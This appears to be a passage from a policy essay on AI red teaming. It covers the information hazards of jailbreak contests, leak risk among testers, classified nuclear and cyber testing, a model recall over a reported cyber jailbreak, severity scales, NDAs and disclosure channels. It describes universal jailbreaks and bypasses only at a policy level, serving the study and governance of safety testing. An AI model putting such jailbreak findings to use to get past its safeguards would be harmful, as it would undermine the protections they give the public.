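Ahmad and colleagues include information hazards among the risks of red teaming itself. They warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and they recommend strict access rules and responsible disclosure. OpenAI asks its testers to document their findings, typically as pairs of prompts and answers with a risk rating and notes on how the tester arrived at it. These records make the findings usable, but they also put the most dangerous material from the test in one place, sorted by severity. Someone who stole them could get that material even if no tester disclosed it.

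### What can leak

The test questions are usually the least dangerous part, since they contain no answers. They are mainly an attention hazard, because even five biosafety questions written by specialists would show an attacker which problems the specialists thought worth asking about. Everyone who enters a public contest sees the questions, while a private programme shows them only to people who have signed an NDA. An organiser can also use stand-in questions, which test the same filters but would do little harm if a model answered them. Keeping questions secret and using stand-ins both make the results harder to interpret, since outsiders can't judge how difficult secret questions were, and a filter may treat a stand-in differently from a real question.

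The model's hazardous answers are most useful to people who lack expertise. Capability tests expose these answers most, because a model without safeguards gives them readily, so few testers get access to one. Contestants in a public competition have to get past the safeguards first. Automatic grading, as in Anthropic's public demo, also limits exposure, because the organiser doesn't have to show anyone a correct answer.

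However, anyone who passed a level of Anthropic's demo learned from the grade, without any laboratory work, that the answer shared enough detail with an unrestricted model's answer to pass. Anthropic could have withheld the grades until the end of the week, but contestants would then have learned more slowly and probably found less.

Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak, whatever they want to ask. Unlike a correct laboratory protocol, a jailbreak may stop working once the developer repairs the weakness, though it may still work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on the strongest model in their contest often succeeded against the others. Public contests leave many people knowing partial jailbreaks, including people who came close to succeeding but never submitted anything. Vetted testers are fewer but may know much more about the defences. AISI, for example,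 read the private reasoning of ChatGPT agent's monitors. Confidential reporting and quick repairs limit the damage from a leak, but they do not warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

A threat scenario would help a skilled group that has not yet chosen a route of attack. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. OpenAI's specialists had to do this when they marked the critical steps where AI could play a central part. Contestants rarely see a whole scenario, so most of the exposure is among vetted experts and staff. A developer can give each tester one step and let only a few people see how the steps fit together, but a tester is then unlikely to notice that two harmless-looking answers are dangerous together.

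Developers also leave sensitive details out of what they publish. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's CBRN safeguards meet its own standard. The company said the internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could enable threat actors, and unfinished analyses. Only the second is a safety concern, and readers can't tell from this explanation alone which of the three accounts for a particular omission.

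Merely knowing that a model has a dangerous ability can be hazardous. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Once one country had shown that a bomb was possible, others had more reason to think they could build one too. With AI, this knowledge helps people who would otherwise have given up or never tried. Public results for each model, like those of Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, may also steer them to the weakest one. Vetted testing also reveals capabilities when a developer publishes a conclusion, such as OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

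The only way to contain a bare fact is to keep it secret, but this deprives customers, legislators and other developers of information they need to protect themselves. Secrecy may also fail. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

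### The discovery calculation in reverse

Adding testers raises the chance of a leak, just as it raises the chance of a discovery. If each of n testers leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.5%. A panel of 20 then has about a 10% chance of a leak, and a crowd of 339, the size of Anthropic's demo, has about an 82% chance. To match the panel's risk, each tester in the crowd would need a leak probability of about 0.03%, or one in 3,400, which no screening could establish for hundreds of strangers.

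This looks like a strong case against open contests, especially since the same crowd had only a 64% chance of finding a universal jailbreak at the rate estimated earlier. But the calculation treats every leak as equally harmful, and the demo's participants did not all have the same things to leak:

| Information from Anthropic's demo | People who had it | Chance of a leak if q is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
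| An answer to the first question | 339 | 82% |
| Answers to all eight questions | 5 | 2.5% |
| The universal jailbreak | 2 | 1% |

The first question concerned protective precautions, so a leaked answer would probably have done little harm. Very few people had the material that could do more harm. The lower two percentages may be too small, because winners have more reason to talk than other contestants do. They can boast about finding a universal jailbreak, and it might help them get work.

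By contrast, all 20 members of a panel that tests a safeguards-off model may have seen complete answers. At the same value of q, a leak from the panel is about a ninth as likely as a leak from the crowd. The panel is therefore the greater risk if its leak would do more than about nine times as much harm, which is plausible if the panel leaks a working protocol and the crowd leaks safety advice. Screening should make a leak from the panel less likely. If it cut q to 0.1%, the chance of a leak among the 20 members would fall to 2%.

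Leaks may not be independent, either, because one stolen password for the testing platform could expose everyone's work. In that case, the amount of material stored there would matter more than the number of testers. Some information also has to stay secret longer. A contestant may have to keep quiet about a jailbreak only until the developer fixes the weakness, while a specialist who has seen a correct weapons protocol has to keep quiet for life.

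An organiser can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting the hazardous information each tester holds, without reducing the number of testers. Gray Swan does this by keeping the models' guardrails on in its public Arena.

### Public questions and secret ones

Anthropic's demo and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty set very similar tasks, but the two companies controlled the information very differently:

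| | Anthropic's demo (2025) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Biosafety |
| Who could read the questions | Anyone | Testers OpenAI had accepted |
| Rule on prompts and answers | Anthropic asked participants to follow its disclosure policy | An NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Main protection | Questions Anthropic was willing to make public | Selection of testers and the NDA |

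Anthropic's approach let outsiders check how much hazardous information it was revealing. On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted the first question on a blog and put it to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 gave a confident answer, with a disclaimer that the answer assumed the reader had legal access and institutional oversight. Neither the question nor an answer to it was much of a secret, which is what an organiser wants from a stand-in question. But getting past a filter on such a question does not prove that the filter would also let through the steps an attacker needs most. Later levels of the demo may have come closer to those steps.

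Willison could also criticise the design. He was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, since a partial one would also show a worrying gap. An outsider can make the same general criticism of OpenAI's bounty, but can't tell whether answers to two of its five questions would be enough to cause harm.

In exchange for that loss of scrutiny, OpenAI can ask about matters too sensitive to post on a website, so its test could be closer to a real attack. Keeping the information contained depends mainly on choosing trustworthy testers. An NDA discourages a tester from publishing a jailbreak to impress others, because OpenAI could sue. It would hardly deter someone who joined to use the jailbreak in secret, and it can't retrieve information that has already spread.

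Anthropic's design is better where harmless questions are a fair test of the filters, because it lets more people take part and keeps less secret. Secrecy is easier to justify in biology if the questions point to promising routes, but OpenAI has not shown that its questions do. It could ask a biologist with no stake in the result to read them and state publicly whether they were difficult and whether they needed to be secret.

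### Nuclear weapons, where the law decides

A developer has considerable freedom to decide what its testers may see in biology and chemistry, but US law leaves it far less in nuclear matters. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

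Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act, however, covers all nuclear information except what the government has removed. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* explains that some people therefore interpret the Act to mean that nuclear information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, officials can also return some information to the Restricted Data category when that is in the interest of national security.

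A public contest on nuclear weapons would therefore risk disclosing classified information even if the model's training data contained no secret documents. Under the "born classified" reading, a design detail that the model derived from public physics could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on a contestant's screen. Nobody with a clearance could tell the contestant whether the detail was right, because confirming it would reveal a secret. An automatic grader with a reliable answer key would also reveal a secret each time it passed an answer.

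The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons, tests models in private instead. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that the pilot would also cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It withheld the findings because the subject was sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

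After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. Checking the classifier required realistic conversations, but Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats and the NNSA could not share secrets. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this process to make the classifier more precise.

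In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, or 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, leaving roughly 80 harmless prompts out of 300. By the rule of three, zero false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

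The classifier raised false alarms on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic concedes that its artificial prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while real conversations often fall in between. The method let both sides keep their information secret, but the test prompts were easier to classify than real conversations.

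### Classified testing beyond nuclear weapons

The US government now also tests other capabilities in classified settings. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support such testing. By then CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

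In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order calls for protections, including nondisclosure requirements and measures against insider risk, so its drafters evidently considered that government testers might leak information.

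The public has learned little about how the programme works. In August, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

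Results have also become harder to find. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported instruction to the testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) confirmed in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

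That counterpart, AISI, published its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A government team can evidently work with a dangerous version of a model and still publish some of the results, so the sensitivity of the testing alone does not easily explain the US centre's silence.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to notice a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work for the Department of Defense in secure facilities, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make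 the final decision.

Adding assessors would increase the risk of a leak, but only modestly. If each person leaks with probability 0.5%, adding ten assessors to a team of 20 raises the chance of a leak from about 10% to 14%. Both figures should be lower with cleared staff. The added risk seems acceptable in exchange for a second opinion on a standard that nobody else can examine.

### Whether the secrets are worth keeping

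Some critics think much of this secrecy protects companies more than the public. Dangerous knowledge is often in libraries already, and R1, a free model, answered Anthropic's question. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". According to the institute's summary of the argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

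Khlaaf made a related complaint when Anthropic held back a model from public release. In remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that the decision served the company's "safety first" image and made it harder for independent experts to check its claims. Another expert, Ajder, disagreed and thought the claims appeared substantial.

There is some historical support for the critics' view. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders, access to classified information is the main source of their power. Kantrowitz thought that openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals did not adopt it.

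The main reply to the objection that this information is already public is that public information can still be hazardous. The facts an attacker needs may be scattered among thousands of papers, many of them wrong or irrelevant, and a model that picks out the right facts and puts them in order saves the attacker most of the search. Specialists' questions and threat scenarios could also shorten that search. The objection doesn't apply to a new jailbreak, which isn't public until someone releases it.

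The evidence on nuclear weapons is mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that the model they tested gave no material uplift on nuclear plans, which fits Khlaaf's view that a model without secret information can't help much. However, it did give material uplift on radiological plans. Even if Claude could not help anyone build a bomb, a classifier could still identify people who were trying to build one.

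The reply justifies keeping some questions, answers, jailbreaks and scenarios secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold figures such as the number of testers, the hours they spent and how many got past the safeguards. A success rate might direct an attacker to the weakest model, but an attacker could find that model by trying a few. Anthropic published all of these figures for its demo. A developer that withholds them is mostly hiding how hard anyone tried to break its safeguards and how well those safeguards worked.

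Somebody still has to decide what is too dangerous to publish. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, warns that publications on nuclear and radiological threats may create information and attention hazards, and promises to release them only after domain experts have reviewed them. Domain experts can recognise dangerous details, but if the companies choose the reviewers, outsiders may suspect them of holding back embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. Bostrom suggests that societies wishing to restrict some research should bring in outsiders, because scholars tend to favour their own field. AI companies could likewise include at least one cleared reviewer who has no ties to the industry and has the right to say publicly when a redaction had nothing to do with safety.

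## Reporting, rating and publishing a finding

Finding a jailbreak improves safety only if someone who can repair the safeguards learns about it. Someone then has to decide how serious the flaw is, how quickly to fix it and what the tester may say about it. The developer usually makes most of these decisions, whether it recruited the tester through an open call or as a vetted expert. But how it recruited them affects whether they can count on a reply and how freely they can speak afterwards.

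| Who found the flaw | Where the report goes | Who rates it | What the finder may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in OpenAI's or Anthropic's private CBRN bounty | The developer, through the bounty programme | The developer, against criteria the participant can't see | Nothing without the developer's consent |
| Commissioned organisation, such as SecureBio | The developer's staff | The organisation, in its own report; the developer decides what to fix | Its conclusions, without hazardous detail |
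| Anyone with a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Uninvited researcher with any other jailbreak | An email address, form or feedback button, if the developer has one | Possibly nobody | Whatever they are willing to risk |

Researchers who test a model uninvited have the most freedom to speak about their findings but are the least likely to get an answer from the developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The paper also reports that Google's Gemini has a thumbs-down button and a form for legal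 complaints, but neither lets a user describe how a jailbreak works.

Commissioned testers at least know whom to contact at the developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and reports that companies listen but dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Both writers look for jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from the better terms they propose, but few people have tried as many of the existing reporting routes.

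Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Either may be true of a particular jailbreak, but a slow repair is a poor reason to refuse a report, because the developer can't start fixing a weakness it doesn't know about.

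### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Looking for dangerous answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, even if the person looking wants to report them. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for this if they act in good faith and follow set rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that the rules companies used to deter misuse also deterred honest researchers, who feared lawsuits and losing their accounts. They called for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. They considered the companies' own access programmes a poor substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

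Better monitoring makes a technical safe harbour harder to provide. OpenAI's enforcement system for ChatGPT agent flagged every active red teamer. It would probably also flag an uninvited researcher acting in good faith, and OpenAI would have no list of names to check. A company could ask researchers to register first, but it would then be choosing who may test, which uninvited researchers are trying to avoid.

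*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic promises not to sue security researchers who follow its bounty rules, but those rules exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that such exclusions are common, so it is unclear whether existing safe harbours give any protection to people who report jailbreaks. They found Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 much better. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

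Anthropic has no equivalent of its cyber programme for biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme just after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline. The timing supports their explanation, but there is also a safety reason for treating the subjects differently. A software maker can patch a flaw once it is reported, but there is no comparable fix for the public's vulnerability to a pathogen. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why an outsider should have no dependable way to report the jailbreak privately.

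### How one finding took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, but only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

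Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no trouble getting attention. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the government's order by raising concerns with the White House.

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026), and within hours Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

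The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic had responded. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said for the government's side that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort.

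Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In Anthropic's later tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as a precaution. In its account of the episode, Anthropic does not address Sacks's claim that it had refused to act.

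Outside commentators mostly argued about the government's response, not the jailbreak. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear, and noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security collected several more reactions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the order "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed "fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited heavy regulation but still considered the order a significant escalation.

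Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

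That outcome doesn't show who was right. The government could say that its pressure produced a better safeguard, while Anthropic could say that the old one had never exposed anything dangerous. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence about the finding, and an outsider with the prompts could repeat it, but it comes from one of the parties. The repair fits Anthropic's view that little was at stake, because Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities.

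### What a nationality rule does to testing

The order could have kept some of the people best able to fix the safeguards from working on them. Rozenshtein points out that even a narrower control, covering only the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), might have had this effect. Commerce did not publish the legal basis for its order, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national counts as exporting it to the country that person comes from, even if both are in the United States. Commerce can impose such a control on a company by letter, without the usual public consultation.

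The effect on outside testing would have been just as sudden. The order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies, so it would have excluded AISI, which is a British government team. It would also have excluded the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's Arena, unless that person is a US citizen. A security clearance would not necessarily have helped, because a foreign national can hold one from an allied government.

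A developer that depends on testers from several countries could agree with the government in advance to exempt named people who are testing or repairing safeguards. Without an exemption, restricting a model because of one flaw also means fewer people can look for the next flaw.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

When Amazon reported its finding, the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate vulnerabilities for about two decades. Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in early July, after starting work on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

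The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

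If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have helped attackers a great deal if it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, but finding it today gives them nothing new because every scanner detects it.

Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 too, given Anthropic's evidence that other public models could do the same things. If the jailbreak helped to make a cyber weapon work, as Sacks said, the rating should have been much higher. With a common scale, both sides would have known what to test, though the scale would not have settled their disagreement. They could have given the same task to other available models and compared the results before anyone withdrew a product.

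Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one very dangerous software flaw, or if no repair is likely soon. This rule limits a developer's ability to play down a finding after scoring it. But a developer that also assigns the four scores can still score leniently, particularly on capability gain, where a zero ends the process.

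A technique gets a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is already public. This is accurate because a public jailbreak is more urgent, but researchers who stay quiet get a lower rating than those who post the technique online. If developers use the scale to set bounties or decide what to fix first, they would be rewarding the behaviour they want to prevent. They could avoid this by setting the reward as if the technique were public.

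It is also unclear how the scale should treat a weakness that several companies share. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, a reviewer could count that model as a tool attackers already have and give the new jailbreak a low score. Every developer could then rate its own weakness as minor because the others have it too.

On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three parts of Anthropic's draft. The proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's scale because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it is still a proposal, and these companies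 are writing a system that would grade jailbreaks of their own models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria that a specialist could apply without the company's help, and to let testers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count such cases in its published statistics. These measures would address lenient scoring more directly than a better formula would. Anthropic's scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks. In biology, assessing the capability gain would often require a panel of specialists like those who disagreed widely in Gupta and colleagues' study.

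### What non-disclosure protects

An NDA gives a developer time to fix a jailbreak before others copy it, which is a good reason for silence at first. Coordinated disclosure in software security works similarly. Traditionally, a researcher waits a few months while the company fixes the flaw, may warn other affected parties privately, and then publishes.

The NDAs for AI bounties go further. Anthropic's CBRN programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's NDA is similarly broad. Some caution is still reasonable after a company fixes a jailbreak, because the same one may work on another company's model. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these NDAs don't clearly let a tester warn the other company. The NDA may therefore leave that company's users exposed to a danger the tester could have helped to remove.

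The Frontier Model Forum partly fills this gap. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Developers can pass on what their testers find, but testers can't make them do so or easily learn whether they did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

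NDAs also make a developer's claims hard to check. If a company announces that nobody in its private bounty found a universal jailbreak, the testers are best placed to contradict it, but they have agreed not to discuss the search. The claim may well be true, but the public has little independent evidence for it. NDAs may also deter some capable testers, which would make a report of no successes less meaningful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought that an NDA was a lot to ask, though a single comment can't show how many others felt the same.

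Findings published without an agreement can be hard to verify safely. In June 2026, Pliny, a well-known independent jailbreaker, posted what appeared to be a bypass of Fable 5. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information already public. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Screenshots can't settle such a dispute. Publishing enough detail for others to repeat the attack could settle it, but would also make the attack available to people who want to misuse it.

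An independent group can publish useful results without fully revealing its methods. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compared four models' safeguards under identical conditions. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Safeguards that hold in one group's test may fail in another's, which is a good reason to let more than one group publish.

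Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let testers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. Testers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems better than permanent silence, because the public would learn a lot from hearing, for example, that somebody found a universal jailbreak and that the company took six weeks to fix it, while an attacker would gain very little.

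They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them, alert every affected company and publish statistics on repair times. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Researchers from six American universities took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool's success depends on developers choosing to respond. A clearinghouse would also hold details of many unrepaired jailbreaks at once, so it would need better security than any single bounty programme.

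Commissioned evaluators have begun to set minimum conditions for their independence, access and transparency. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has written these into a standard called AEF-1. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators share as much as possible by default, including enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

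Common standards are useful because a single organisation that insists on publishing may lose the work to one that doesn't. If most respected evaluators ask for the same terms, a developer that refuses those terms will have trouble finding a credible replacement. Individual bounty participants have much less bargaining power because they apply one by one, and a developer that loses an applicant over the NDA can accept the next.

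## Who counts as a participant when the knowledge is specialist

Someone can attack a model for weeks in a public competition without having any say in what the developer tests or what it does with the results, even though open entry makes the competition look democratic. If a participant is someone with a say in those decisions, that contestant is closer to a hired tool. Payment doesn't settle the question, since a paid consultant may have a lot of influence and an unpaid volunteer may have none.

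### How much say testers have

The best-known scale of participation comes from city planning. In the 1960s, US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods called for residents to take part, and Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted what happened into eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials either use residents' names to endorse a plan or treat residents as the problem and try to cure them. On the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, residents may hear and be heard, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents can bargain with officials or outvote them only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

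At a meeting in New Haven, an official asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against each part of a proposal, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The residents had played no part in drawing up the proposal.

Consultation can still improve a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead, though they could have ignored the advice.

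Arnstein also warns that officials can hire people on any rung, whether to use their skills or to keep them quiet. Gray Swan's habit of hiring its best contestants therefore doesn't show how much influence they have. The ladder can be applied to AI testing by asking who decides what:

| Tester | What the tester decides | What others decide | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant in a typical public competition | How to attack | Targets, judging, repairs and release | Informing |
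| Member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | How to explore, with suggestions about what to test | Final scope, repairs and release | Consultation |
| Commissioned organisation, such as SecureBio | Its own tests and, within agreed limits, what it publishes | Repairs and release | Partnership over the testing, consultation over the release |

By this measure, the most open form of recruitment gives each person the least say. The 2024 DEF CON contest gave entrants more say by letting them choose which flaws to look for, but neither they nor the other testers can stop a release.

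The comparison with city planning fails in one respect, because Arnstein's residents had a claim to be heard when officials were rebuilding their neighbourhoods. Contestants enter because they enjoy breaking models or want the prize money, and a catastrophe would not hurt them more than anyone else. Even if the 4,508 entrants in Hazard Hunt had run the whole contest themselves, the public would have had no more control over AI than before.

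### Experts without certificates

Someone who wants the public to have more say in general may still doubt that it should have any in virology. The public may not accept technical decisions made only by certified experts. Including more people helps with that, but someone then has to decide where to stop. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) propose including people based on their relevant experience, whether or not they are certified.

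They distinguish two levels of expertise: contributory expertise, which is knowing enough to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, which is knowing enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who do it. Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. According to a book review in American Scientist, he studied the field's physicists for so long that he could pass for an expert in discussion, though he could not do their experiments or mathematics.

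Collins and Evans's main case concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills where their sheep grazed. The farmers knew a great deal about the sheep and about how rainwater behaved on the hills, but they had no scientific qualifications, and the government's scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise, which in some respects exceeded the scientists' own.

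The farmers did not need to learn to talk like scientists. Two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one of them understands the other's language, and that group is then responsible for combining it properly. If the scientists won't make the effort, someone who speaks the language of both groups should represent the farmers.

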